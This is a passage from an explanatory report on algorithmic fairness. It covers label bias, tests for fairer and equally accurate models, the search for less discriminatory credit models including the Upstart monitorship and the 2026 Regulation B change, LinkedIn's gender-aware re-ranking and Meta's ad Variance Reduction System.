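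The proof requires strong assumptions about the true population. It assumes that the best classifier accepts the same share of each group and makes mistakes at the same rate, η, everywhere, so the groups have equal base rates. It also assumes that the errors in B's records are random among qualified people and, separately, among unqualified people, and that the learner has unlimited data and can use or infer group membership.

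Suppose group A has 300 people and group B has 100. The best classifier accepts half of each group and is wrong about 20% of people. Of the 50 people it accepts in B, 40 are qualified, but the records list half of those 40 as unqualified. Judged by the records, accepting the 50 would be 30 mistakes and rejecting them would be only 20, so an ordinary learner rejects everyone in B.

The constraint prevents this, because the learner could reject everyone in B only by also rejecting everyone in A. Its errors among the 150 people it would have accepted in A would then rise from 30 to 120, while its apparent errors in B would fall by only 10. The best classifier still meets the constraint on the biased records. It accepts 80% of the people in B who are truly qualified (40 of 50) and 80% of those the records list as qualified (20 of 25).

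More generally, let r be B's share of the population and ν the share of B's qualified people whom the records mislabel. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of B's qualified and unqualified people who appear in the data. The constraint recovers the best classifier if both of these hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The first condition stops the learner from doing better on the records by rejecting everyone, and the second stops it from doing better by accepting everyone. If B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both conditions hold even if the records mislabel nearly all of B's qualified people.

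The guarantee no longer holds if group B is too large or the outcome is too hard to predict. For example, if B is half the population, η is 30%, and the records mislabel 90% of B's qualified people, the constrained learner rejects everyone in both groups.

Whether the method works also depends on the constraint. If the constraint also requires equal false positive rates, the method fails when the records mislabel people. In the example above, the 20 mislabelled people whom the best classifier rightly accepts look like false positives, so the classifier appears to violate the constraint. Requiring equal selection rates fails when qualified people are missing from the data. If half of B is qualified and half of those qualified people are missing, a perfect classifier would accept only a third of the people who remain.

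*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints, types of data bias and classifiers, but still requires the best classifier on the true data to be fair. A designer cannot use either theorem to determine whether the groups really are alike.

### Arrests as a record of offending

Label bias is an obvious concern with arrest data. Blum and Stangl cite evidence that arrest rates for some crimes differ greatly between groups that commit them at similar rates. Wick and colleagues point out that the Broward data count anyone the police did not catch as not having reoffended.

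If Black and white defendants in Broward actually reoffended at the same rate, and police arrested only guilty people, the gap in recorded reoffending (51% versus 39%) would mean that Black reoffenders were about 1.3 times as likely as white reoffenders to be arrested within two years. A smaller difference in policing would explain part of the gap. The data don't show how much of the gap comes from policing, because they include no measure of offending that is independent of the police.

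The theorem is not much help here. It assumes that one group's records are accurate, but some offences go unrecorded in every group. It also assumes that errors fall at random, but police find more crime in the places they patrol most. Those patrols also affect a defendant's previous arrests, which risk scores often use as an input.

### Could label bias justify any correction?

Anyone who dislikes a model's results can claim that its records are biased. Suppose the second group of job applicants really had only 30 qualified people. The records would look the same, but selecting 50 people from that group would mean at least 20 real mistakes. Wick and colleagues leave practitioners to decide whether assuming equality is reasonable in their setting. Someone who assumes equality without evidence can justify any correction that makes the results equal.

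The best solution is to measure the outcome independently. Diagnoses and laboratory tests provided such a measure for the care-management score, and sale prices can provide one for property tax assessments. An independent measure also keeps the correction from going too far, because it shows how large the gap is and when it has closed.

Such measures can have their own errors. Patients who see a doctor less often may have fewer diagnoses on record, and Black patients at the hospital made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9). Missing diagnoses would hide illness among Black patients, so the true gap was probably larger than the measured one. A more serious problem is that hospitals assume the sickest patients benefit most from care management. If that assumption is wrong, the number of illnesses is also a flawed target.

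### Testing whether a model could be better on both counts

Even when people agree on the target, an organisation may say that it cannot reduce a disparity without losing accuracy. This matters in US disparate impact cases, because a policy that serves a legitimate purpose can still be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues devised a statistical test for whether such an alternative exists in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024).

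The analyst uses half of the data to build a rival model. They use the other half to test whether the rival is more accurate for both groups and has a smaller gap between them. All three improvements must be statistically significant. A single split could produce a lucky result, and an analyst who wanted to find discrimination could keep trying new splits until one did. The analyst therefore repeats the test with different random splits and uses the median p-value, which must be below half the usual threshold.

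Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to the care-management score, using data on 48,784 patients. They measured accuracy by the average number of chronic illnesses among the patients selected from each group, and unfairness by the difference between those averages. Both the existing score and the alternatives selected about 3% of patients, and neither used race. Across seven splits of the data, replacing the existing score raised the average number of illnesses from 6.5 to 7.6 among selected Black patients and from 5.1 to 7.4 among selected white patients, and the gap fell from 1.4 to 0.25. The test's median p-value was 0.0001. The test also supported the stronger conclusion that a model could cut the disparity by 64% without losing accuracy for either group.

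A hospital could not defend the old score's disparity as necessary for finding the sickest patients. But when Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by cost instead, they could not establish that any improvement was possible. The test takes the target as given, so it can detect label bias only if the analyst supplies a better measure of the outcome. Even when the test does not establish that improvement is possible, a better model may still exist that the analyst has not found.

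Organisations often see the outcome for only some people. A lender, for example, does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. According to Fallah and colleagues, Liu and colleagues proposed a method in 2026 for estimating the fairness-accuracy frontier from such incomplete records.

### Locating the remaining error

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-audited the care-management score in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, using a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team had released in place of real records to protect patients' privacy. They converted the cost score into a prediction of illness, sorted patients into "pockets" of people with similar features that predict illness, and measured the average error in each pocket.

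The score had no detectable error overall, but it underpredicted illness in a group of sicker patients that accounted for a third of the patient-years, and overpredicted it in the rest. Black patients were overrepresented in the underpredicted group, and a gap between Black and white patients remained within it. Part of the racial gap therefore came from an error that affected sick patients of both races. A developer could fix that part without considering race, and Black patients would benefit more because a larger share of them are in that group.

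A better target can still leave some difference in treatment. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) examines models that score job or university applications, and measures bias by how much the score changes when an application looks as if it came from a man instead of a woman. The damage from a biased label depends on how much the label favours one sex and how well the model can infer an applicant's sex from the application. But the paper proves that some bias can remain even when a model learns from unbiased labels.

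## Credit models: choosing among models that predict almost equally well

The hospital made its score fairer by changing what the score predicted. Lenders have less room to do that because repayment is close to what they care about. US law also prohibits them from scoring applicants by race. Many instead train several models to predict the same outcome, then pick one that predicts about as well as the best but leaves a smaller gap in approvals between groups. Lawyers and researchers call such a model a less discriminatory algorithm.

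### Equal accuracy, different approvals

Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from one group would repay a loan, and the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 60%. Models X and Y are both calibrated. Model X gives 30 people an 80% chance and the other 70 about 37%. Model Y gives 50 people a 68% chance and the other 50 32%.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30 | 50 |
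| Approved but would not repay | 6 | 16 |
| Refused but would repay | 26 | 16 |
| Total mistakes | 32 | 32 |
| Average score | 50% | 50% |

The two models make the same number of mistakes, but Y approves 20 more people. Accuracy depends on the sum of wrong approvals and wrong refusals, while the number of approvals depends on the difference between them:

approvals = people who would repay + wrong approvals − wrong refusals

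If X and Y treat every other group alike, switching from X to Y moves the gap between groups by 20 points without changing accuracy or adding statistical bias.

Researchers call this model multiplicity. It arises partly because training involves chance. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, mention the sample of training records, the order in which the algorithm processes them, and the set of variables included. Changing any of these may produce a model that is just as accurate but wrong about different people.

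Equally accurate models can produce different profits. If the lender gains 2 units on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default, as in the earlier lending example, it earns 30 units from this group with X and 20 with Y.

### How a lender searches

In the oldest method, the lender removes one variable, retrains the model, records the accuracy and the gap between groups, then puts the variable back and removes the next. This takes little computation and is easy to explain to a regulator. It works poorly when variables overlap, because a complex model can recover much of the missing information from the others.

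A lender can also train hundreds or thousands of candidate models, varying the training sample, the random seed, the variables used and the algorithm's settings. It discards those whose accuracy falls too far below the best, then picks the remaining model with the smallest gap between groups. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, suggest first comparing different families of model, such as regressions and decision trees, because this takes less effort than tuning one family exhaustively.

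The most direct method changes what the algorithm tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises prediction error. The lender can add a penalty:

prediction error + w × gap between groups

When w is zero, this is ordinary training, and as w rises the algorithm gives up more accuracy to narrow the gap. In a variant called adversarial debiasing, a second model analyses the disparities in the first and feeds the result back into the first model's training. Samad and several co-authors work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation. They report that a related technique, which they had earlier applied to mortgage models, cut racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20% without reducing accuracy.

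### When the choice biases the scores

If none of the candidate models is statistically biased for any group, the model the lender picks won't be either. But a model can pass an overall accuracy test and still predict too high or too low on average for one group, and each way of searching can favour such models.

With random retraining, the average score for a small group will vary a little between candidate models. A lender that picks the model with the most approvals in that group is more likely to get one that overstates the group's chances of repaying. Dropping a variable adds bias if the variable explained part of a real difference in repayment between groups, for the same reason that leaving race out of the kidney equation did. A fairness penalty carries the greatest risk of bias because it favors models with smaller gaps between groups, whether or not the groups' outcomes differ.

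To check for this, the lender tests calibration by group, especially near the cutoff, on loans it didn't use to train the candidates or choose among them. This takes a lot of data. If a model predicts that 8% of 1,000 borrowers in a group will default and 10% do, the gap is only about twice what chance would typically produce.

The check also misses the applicants who matter most to the decision, those the old model refused and the new one would approve, because the lender has no repayment records for them. The lender can get some records by lending to a few of these applicants as an experiment.

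### Experiments on public data

Hays and colleagues tested how much retraining alone can help. They used US data on income, employment and mortgages, along with three common kinds of model. For each combination of dataset and model type, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each sample. The gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5%. So in most cases a firm could have chosen the model with the smallest gap and lost very little accuracy.

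The largest exception was random forests (models that average many decision trees) trained on New York mortgage applications from 2017. Choosing the forest with the smallest gap might have reduced accuracy by about 5%. But these models predicted whether the lender made the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it, so the 5% is a loss of accuracy in predicting lenders' past decisions.

The small samples probably make the method look more powerful than it would be at a bank. Models trained on 3,000 people vary a good deal by chance, while a large lender may have millions of records, so its models would vary less. Hays and colleagues say their results may not carry over to industry. They also measured accuracy and selection rates but not calibration, so the experiments do not show whether the fairer models had biased scores.

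Lenders worry that a search like this has no natural end, and Hays and colleagues offer a rule for stopping. The expected gain from training one more model is the chance that it beats the best so far, times the average improvement if it does. After t models, with 95% confidence, that chance is at most

1 − (20(t − 1) + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

which is 11% after 60 models and 1% after 1,000. The improvement cannot exceed the current gap, since the gap can't fall below zero. If the best model so far has a gap of 10 points, one more should narrow it by at most 1.1 points on average after 60 models, and by 0.1 after 1,000. The lender stops when that is worth less than the cost of training.

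This limit is cautious because it assumes almost nothing about how the models vary. In the experiments, the true gain from each extra model had dropped to hundredths of a percent by about the 60th model. Computing costs are not much of an obstacle at this scale either. Hays and colleagues estimate that renting the machines to train all of their roughly four million models would have cost about $165.

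Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) found smaller gains in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They trained 100 models at a time, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of people, and measured its gap on another. On census data about income, retrained random forests narrowed the gap by about one percentage point and became slightly more accurate. Decision trees narrowed it by 4.5 points with no significant loss of performance, while logistic regression narrowed it by 1.7 points and performed worse. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no reliable improvement.

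The model that the search picked using the first set of people was often not the fairest on the second. With retrained random forests, it was the fairest only 37% of the time. A lender that searches honestly will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves fairer, and Laufer and colleagues warn against treating that as evidence of bad faith.

### What the mathematics rules out

A lender might argue that no fairer model can exist because base rates differ. Laufer and colleagues show when this is true. They measure a model's usefulness as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ sets how much wrong approvals matter. A perfect model scores 1, and its gap in approvals equals the difference in base rates. There are two cheap ways to close that gap: refuse some good borrowers in the group with the higher base rate, or approve some bad ones in the other group.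 Whichever loses less gives the highest usefulness possible with equal approvals:

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, b₁ and b₂ are their base rates (b₁ is higher), and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay. If a lender's model scores U* or less, some other rule has equal approvals and is at least as useful. If the model scores more than U*, any rule with equal approvals is less useful than the model.

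In practice, lenders' models are far from this limit. For the 200 applicants in the lending example, with λ at 1, U* is 0.90, while the lender's single cutoff achieves only 0.41. By the theorem, some rule equalises approvals without lowering that 0.41. The theorem allows rules that select individuals by whether they will in fact repay, but the lender could not tell apart people with the same score, so it always did worse by equalising. The theorem shows that unequal base rates do not make a trade-off inevitable for a mediocre model, but it does not show that anyone can build the better one.

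Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the model with the smallest possible gap is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. A lender with full knowledge of the population could still get as close as it liked to the best model in reasonable time. The lender could therefore blame this difficulty for missing the very best model, but not for missing one much better than its own.

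Their last result concerns courts. If no two applicants are identical, a useless rule can be perfectly accurate on a lender's old records and have no gap among its later applicants. It approves the people in the old records who repaid, rejects those who didn't, and approves everyone who came later. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by how a model can reasonably be expected to perform on new people, and accept that a court will have to use judgement.

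### What US lenders do

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders test their models. Everyone they spoke to at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team. These teams check variables for links to protected traits, then test for gaps between groups in the riskiest models, such as those that decide approvals and prices. If they find a large enough gap, many look for an alternative model.

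Most interviewees said their main method was dropping one variable at a time, though several thought this no longer worked on complex models. A few described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% to 2% of the best. Others worked with firms that would accept no loss of performance, which a former regulator called "0 change" companies. One interviewee said modellers would argue over a change of 0.000001 in AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks people.

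The fair lending team advises, but the business side decides whether to adopt the alternative model and usually how much performance loss to allow. An executive can reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. Some interviewees thought their firms were inconsistent, since a lender may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet refuse a much smaller loss to reduce a disparity. This criticism is reasonable for firms that call any loss intolerable, but weaker for a firm that avoids losses when it can and tolerates ageing models because retraining costs money.

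At one lender, the team compares each group's predicted default rate with its past rate and treats the model as low risk if they match. This useful check is close to a test for statistical bias, but passing it doesn't justify skipping a search for other models, because models X and Y would both pass even though one approves 20 more people than the other.

Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders or state regulators, and their sample was not representative. The interviews show that firms differ enormously, but we can't use them to estimate what share of lenders accept a 2% loss or how often a search finds a usable model.

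### The Upstart dispute

Upstart runs an online platform that scores applicants for consumer loans, which banks and investors fund. Its model uses unusual data, including where applicants went to college. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center objected that this could harm Black and Hispanic applicants. The three parties appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Under their agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the firm was to look for alternatives that maintained the model's "predictiveness".

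The monitor's main results are in Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022). The monitor found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants', which met its threshold for searching for alternative models. It then tried many combinations of variables and settings, and focused on two candidates. "Error" in the table is Upstart's own measure, which covers both default and early repayment. The public report does not give the original model's error, so the increases in error cannot be converted to percentages.

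| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approvals compared with white applicants | Gap narrows for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 90% for every group tested |
| Loans accepted by applicants | up 3.7% | up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | down 3.6% | down 12.2% |

The monitor based the amount of extra error it would tolerate on how uncertain the original model's performance was. Upstart tests a model by splitting its data into parts, training on all but one, measuring the error on the part left out, and repeating this for each part. The average of these results had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had already accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so an alternative within 10 points of the original would serve its business equally well. Model 2 was within that limit, but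 Model 4 was not.

Upstart objected that this would compromise accuracy too much. Comparing two models on the same parts of the data measures the difference between them directly. Suppose the original model's errors on three parts are 480, 500 and 520, and the alternative's are 485, 505 and 525. Each model's error varies by 40 points across the parts, but the alternative's is 5 points higher on every part.

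Upstart's method is better for finding out whether a model is worse. Over many loans, luck in a single test averages out, but a consistent loss of 5 points remains. The monitor's limit also depends on how much testing the lender does, when a tolerance for lost accuracy ought to depend on what the loss costs. The monitor calculated that with 15 parts instead of five, the limit would shrink from 10 points to about 5.

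The monitor reasonably replied that a difference can be real and still not matter. In one experiment, it trained two simpler models on older loans. The fairer one was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. Some later data had influenced the choice of variables, so this was not a fully independent test. Model 2 was also as good as the original at identifying defaulters.

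The profit estimates favour the original model because they are calculated as if its predictions were exactly right. When the monitor checked the models against past borrowers, all three overpredicted default. Model 4 had the largest error of the candidates on Upstart's measure but the smallest average bias in predicting default. The public reports give this result only for borrowers as a whole, not by race.

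Upstart never used Model 2 because it had already replaced the original model by the time the monitor finished. It adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, but the two sides were deadlocked over accuracy when the monitorship ended, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). Upstart argued that it depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor answered that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, since it built the original to do best on that measure. In the monitor's experience, some trade-off between fairness and accuracy is common. Upstart developed its own method of finding alternative models and said the method could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not validate this claim.

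Upstart also checks whether its model overpredicts default for a protected group compared with others. The monitor agreed that such an error would be serious but treated it as separate from a gap in approvals. The monitor's conditions ruled out any alternative that predicted risk meaningfully less accurately for another protected group. Model 2 was never tested against that condition because Upstart had moved on, so we don't know whether the best-documented alternative in US lending would have had biased scores.

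One change that Upstart made before the testing began looks more like a deliberate adjustment. Its model groups colleges by their graduates' average income. For colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group, Upstart now measures that income relative to the average for such colleges. Suppose that average is $40,000, and the average for other colleges is $50,000. A college in the first group whose graduates earn $44,000 would then count the same as one in the second whose graduates earn $55,000, because both are 10% above their group's average. This biases the score if graduates of the two colleges repay at different rates, but removes bias if the first college's graduates repay more reliably than their incomes suggest. The monitor's public reports include no test of which is true.

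### Using race to choose but not to score

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act forbid disparate treatment. With narrow exceptions, a credit model may not use a protected trait, or a variable that predicts default mainly because it stands in for one. This rules out separate cutoffs by race. But lenders need data on race to measure racial gaps, and outside mortgage lending they seldom have it, so they estimate each applicant's race from surname and address.

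Many firms keep these estimates from their model builders. One engineer told Black and colleagues that builders were instructed to change a model without seeing the test results they needed to know how. Another firm gives its builders a tool that reports the gap but limits how often they can run it, because someone who tried 150 versions could indirectly bring race back into the model.

Some firms' lawyers accept using group data to choose among finished models, since no applicant's score then depends on race. They are more wary of a fairness penalty, which uses group data during training. Black and colleagues disagree that the law requires such caution, and they found that the caution leaves many lenders with weaker methods. The distinction between choosing and training is hard to defend statistically, because a long search through finished models can produce the same model as a penalty,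 and either can bias the scores.

The law makes an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders openly offer better terms to disadvantaged groups. Upstart proposed one, with lower rates targeted by census tract, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it. Such a programme can change the price of a loan without changing the prediction of default.

### After the change to Regulation B

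Lenders have searched for alternatives mainly because regulators expected them to. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on 21 July (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). According to KPMG (2026), the Bureau reasoned that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" a trait, and that these words do not refer to an action's effects. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, and the consumer group NCLC thinks for-profit lenders can now hardly offer them.

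Disparate treatment remains illegal. Lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules of their own.

The Bureau's reading of the Act may not survive in court. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the Act itself prohibits disparate impact, and changing the regulation cannot remove that prohibition. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule, which another lawsuit in the District of Columbia was already challenging (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

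Unless one of these suits succeeds, a company that makes only personal loans in a state without its own rule faces little risk from federal regulators if it ignores a fairer model that predicts just as well. One person whom Black and colleagues interviewed before the Bureau finalised the change said their firm would not review its models for disparities at all if the law did not make it risky to skip the review.

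## Recruiter searches and housing ads: changing the order of a ranked list

Only one item can be first in a ranked list, whereas a lender can approve one good applicant without refusing another. LinkedIn shows recruiters a ranked list of candidates, and Meta ranks the ads that compete for space on a user's screen. Both companies have adjusted these rankings to even out results between groups, without changing what their models predict.

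### Attention falls with position

People tend to read a list from the top and stop once they find something satisfactory, as *Fair ranking* (2022), a review of the field, explains. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines position bias as the share of users who look at a given place in a list. Companies can measure it with eye-tracking, or estimate it by swapping results and comparing clicks. The exposure of a person in the list is the position bias of their place, averaged over many lists if their place varies.

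A yes-or-no decision treats everyone above the cutoff alike, but in a ranked list a slightly lower score can mean much less attention. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018) illustrates this with job seekers. Suppose five men and five women match a recruiter's search, and a model predicts each person's chance of replying with interest to a message. In the table, attention falls as 1/log₂(position + 1), as researchers often assume, and is scaled so that first place gets 100.

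| Position | Attention | Ordered by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Man, 60% | Man, 60% |
| 2 | 63 | Man, 59% | Woman, 55% |
| 3 | 50 | Man, 58% | Man, 59% |
| 4 | 43 | Man, 57% | Woman, 54% |
| 5 | 39 | Man, 56% | Man, 58% |
| 6 | 36 | Woman, 55% | Woman, 53% |
| 7 | 33 | Woman, 54% | Man, 57% |
| 8 | 32 | Woman, 53% | Woman, 52% |
| 9 | 30 | Woman, 52% | Man, 56% |
| 10 | 29 | Woman, 51% | Woman, 51% |

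When the list is ranked by score, the men get 295 units of attention and the women get 160. The men get over 80% more attention, although their average score is only 9% higher (58% against 53%).

The last column follows a rule that, wherever the recruiter stops reading, each gender must fill at least half the places up to that point, rounded down. Nobody's score changes. The highest-scoring woman moves from sixth place to second, which raises her exposure from 36 to 63, while the lowest-scoring man drops from fifth place to ninth. If recruiters message candidates in proportion to the attention each candidate gets, the share of messages that get an interested reply falls from 56.6% to 56.3%.

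The men still get about a quarter more exposure, because a man comes first in each pair. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) treats equal exposure as the ranking version of equal selection rates. The site could achieve it here by starting the alternating order with a woman in every other search. Another standard gives people exposure in proportion to their scores. The men would then get only 9% more, so by this standard even the re-ranked list favours them. Sometimes no order can meet this standard. If one candidate scores very high and the rest score close to zero, whoever comes second gets more exposure than their score warrants.

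### How LinkedIn re-ranks candidates

LinkedIn sells a search tool called Recruiter to companies looking for staff. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), who worked at LinkedIn, describe in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* how the company made Recruiter's results reflect the gender mix of the people who qualify for each search. The system first finds every member who matches the recruiter's criteria and counts the men and women among them, using inferred gender. A model then scores each candidate by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire.

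The re-ranking algorithm fills the list from the top. For each place k, it does the following:

1. It multiplies k by each gender's share of the qualified pool. Rounded down, the result is the minimum number of that gender among the first k people, and rounded up, it is the maximum.
2. If either gender is below its minimum, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that gender.
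3. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that has not reached its maximum.

If women make up 30% of the pool, at least one must appear by fourth place, a second by seventh and a third by tenth. Geyik and colleagues prove that the method always meets these minimums with two or three groups. With four or more, it can miss one because two groups may need the same place. They designed another algorithm that avoids this by planning several places ahead, but in simulations the simpler method kept higher-scoring candidates near the top, and it was enough for gender.

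LinkedIn changed the order of the list but not the scores, so any statistical bias already in the scores remains. Taking the best candidates of each gender in fixed proportions works like setting a separate threshold for each gender. Geyik and colleagues preferred to change the list because this step can follow any model. It can also come after other rules that change the results, such as one that removes people who already work at the recruiter's company.

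### The experiment on recruiters

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn showed re-ranked results to a random half of several hundred thousand Recruiter users and the original order to the rest.

| | Original order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew against the worse-off gender, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent by recruiters | – | within 1%, not significant |
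| Messages accepted by candidates | – | within 1%, not significant |

Skew is the logarithm of the ratio of a gender's share of the top 100 to its share of the qualified pool, so zero means the two shares are equal. LinkedIn then gave the re-ranked results to all Recruiter users worldwide.

The 33% figure is poor evidence that the model was unfair to anyone, because the test is strict. A search counts as representative only if both genders meet their minimum at every position. When the pool is half women, a list that opens with two men fails, and each successive pair must contain one man and one woman. A top ten drawn from that pool in random order would pass only about 3% of the time. The skew figure uses whichever gender was worse off in each search, so it does not show whether women or men were at a disadvantage.

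The business result is more convincing. With hundreds of thousands of users, a large drop in messages would have shown up. Any loss should also be small when many people match a search, because the candidates who swap places near the top will often have similar scores. But an accepted message is still several steps away from a job. The published results do not include hires or the number of messages each gender received, so they show that women and men appeared in the right proportions, but not that either group got more work.

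They also give no calibration figures by gender. If the model scored women too low, re-ranking partly corrected the error. If its scores were right, re-ranking moved the list away from the best prediction, and the resulting loss was too small for the experiment to detect.

### Matching the qualified pool or the whole membership

LinkedIn could instead have made every list match the gender mix of its whole membership. Suppose half of all members are women, but 900 men and 100 women match a search for an unusual trade, and the recruiter reads the first 100 names.

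| List matches | Women shown | Men shown |
|---|---|---|
| The qualified pool | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 |
| The whole membership | 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 |

Matching the gender mix of the qualified pool gives qualified men and women the same one-in-ten chance of appearing. If men's and women's scores are distributed similarly, this hardly changes who appears. Matching the gender mix of the membership would show half the qualified women and one in 18 of the qualified men, passing over many men in favor of women with lower scores.

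Geyik and colleagues compare the first rule to equal true positive rates and the second to equal selection rates. The first comparison works only if everyone who matches the search is qualified. The first rule also takes the recruiter's criteria as given. A search that requires ten years of unbroken employment will exclude many people who took time off to raise children, and the algorithm will reproduce the gender mix of those who remain. Recruiters could take the resulting list as proof that their search was fair.

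### Meta's ad auction

Meta's ranking determines which ads a person sees. In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused the company of discriminating in how it delivered housing ads, partly through algorithms that relied on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a system it calls the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

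Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. When space opens on a user's screen, Meta holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user and ranks them by total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta usually sets the bid, within the advertiser's budget. If Meta predicts that one group will click more, an advertiser can aim an ad at everyone in a city and still reach mostly that group.

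VRS compares an ad's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days, with each person weighted by how many ads they saw. The actual audience is measured in impressions, meaning single showings of the ad. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's shares of the two audiences, which is not what statisticians mean by variance. Suppose the eligible audience is 60% white, 20% Hispanic, 15% Black and 5% other, and these groups receive 50%, 18%, 28% and 4% of the impressions. The differences are 10, 2, 13 and 1 points, so the variance is 13%, the share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two audiences to match. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode.

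When the variance is too high, VRS multiplies the bid up or down for particular users. Suppose an ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05, and its strongest rival has a total value of 0.20. For a user with a 2% chance of clicking, the ad's total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, so it wins. For a user with a 1% chance, its total value is 0.15, so it loses. If the second user resembles people the ad has been missing, VRS might multiply the bid by 1.6 while leaving the predicted chance of clicking at 1%. The ad's total value is then 10 × 1.6 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.21, which is enough to win the space.

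VRS thus adjusts bids without changing predictions. A machine-learning model sets the direction of each adjustment using the latest variance figures and a numerical summary of the user that does not explicitly include race or sex. The ad may get fewer clicks as a result, but clicks are a poor measure of who needs a home, so the audience most likely to click was not obviously the right one.

### The compliance targets

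The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads whose variance had to stay below 10% and below 5%, and these targets rose in three stages during 2023. The table, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), covers ads with at least 300 impressions.

| Variance | Target by April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 80.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
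| Sex, 5% or less | 68.5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 69.7% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 48.5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met slightly higher targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. The settlement's independent reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and got exactly the same percentages. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but is weaker evidence that the totals were correct, because Guidehouse could not check them against records of individual users. Instead, it tested Meta's methods on invented data for ten million users.

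### Fewer people reached, at a higher cost

Imana and colleagues tested VRS from outside Meta by buying ads in pairs that differed only in whether VRS applied. Meta applies VRS when an advertiser labels an ad as housing. Real housing ads must carry the label, so the researchers advertised other things, including golf, a hair product, universities and insurance, and labelled one ad in each pair as housing. They ran 36 pairs, spending $20 on each ad over 24 hours. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

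In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. There was less to correct for sex, because the variance was already under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS.

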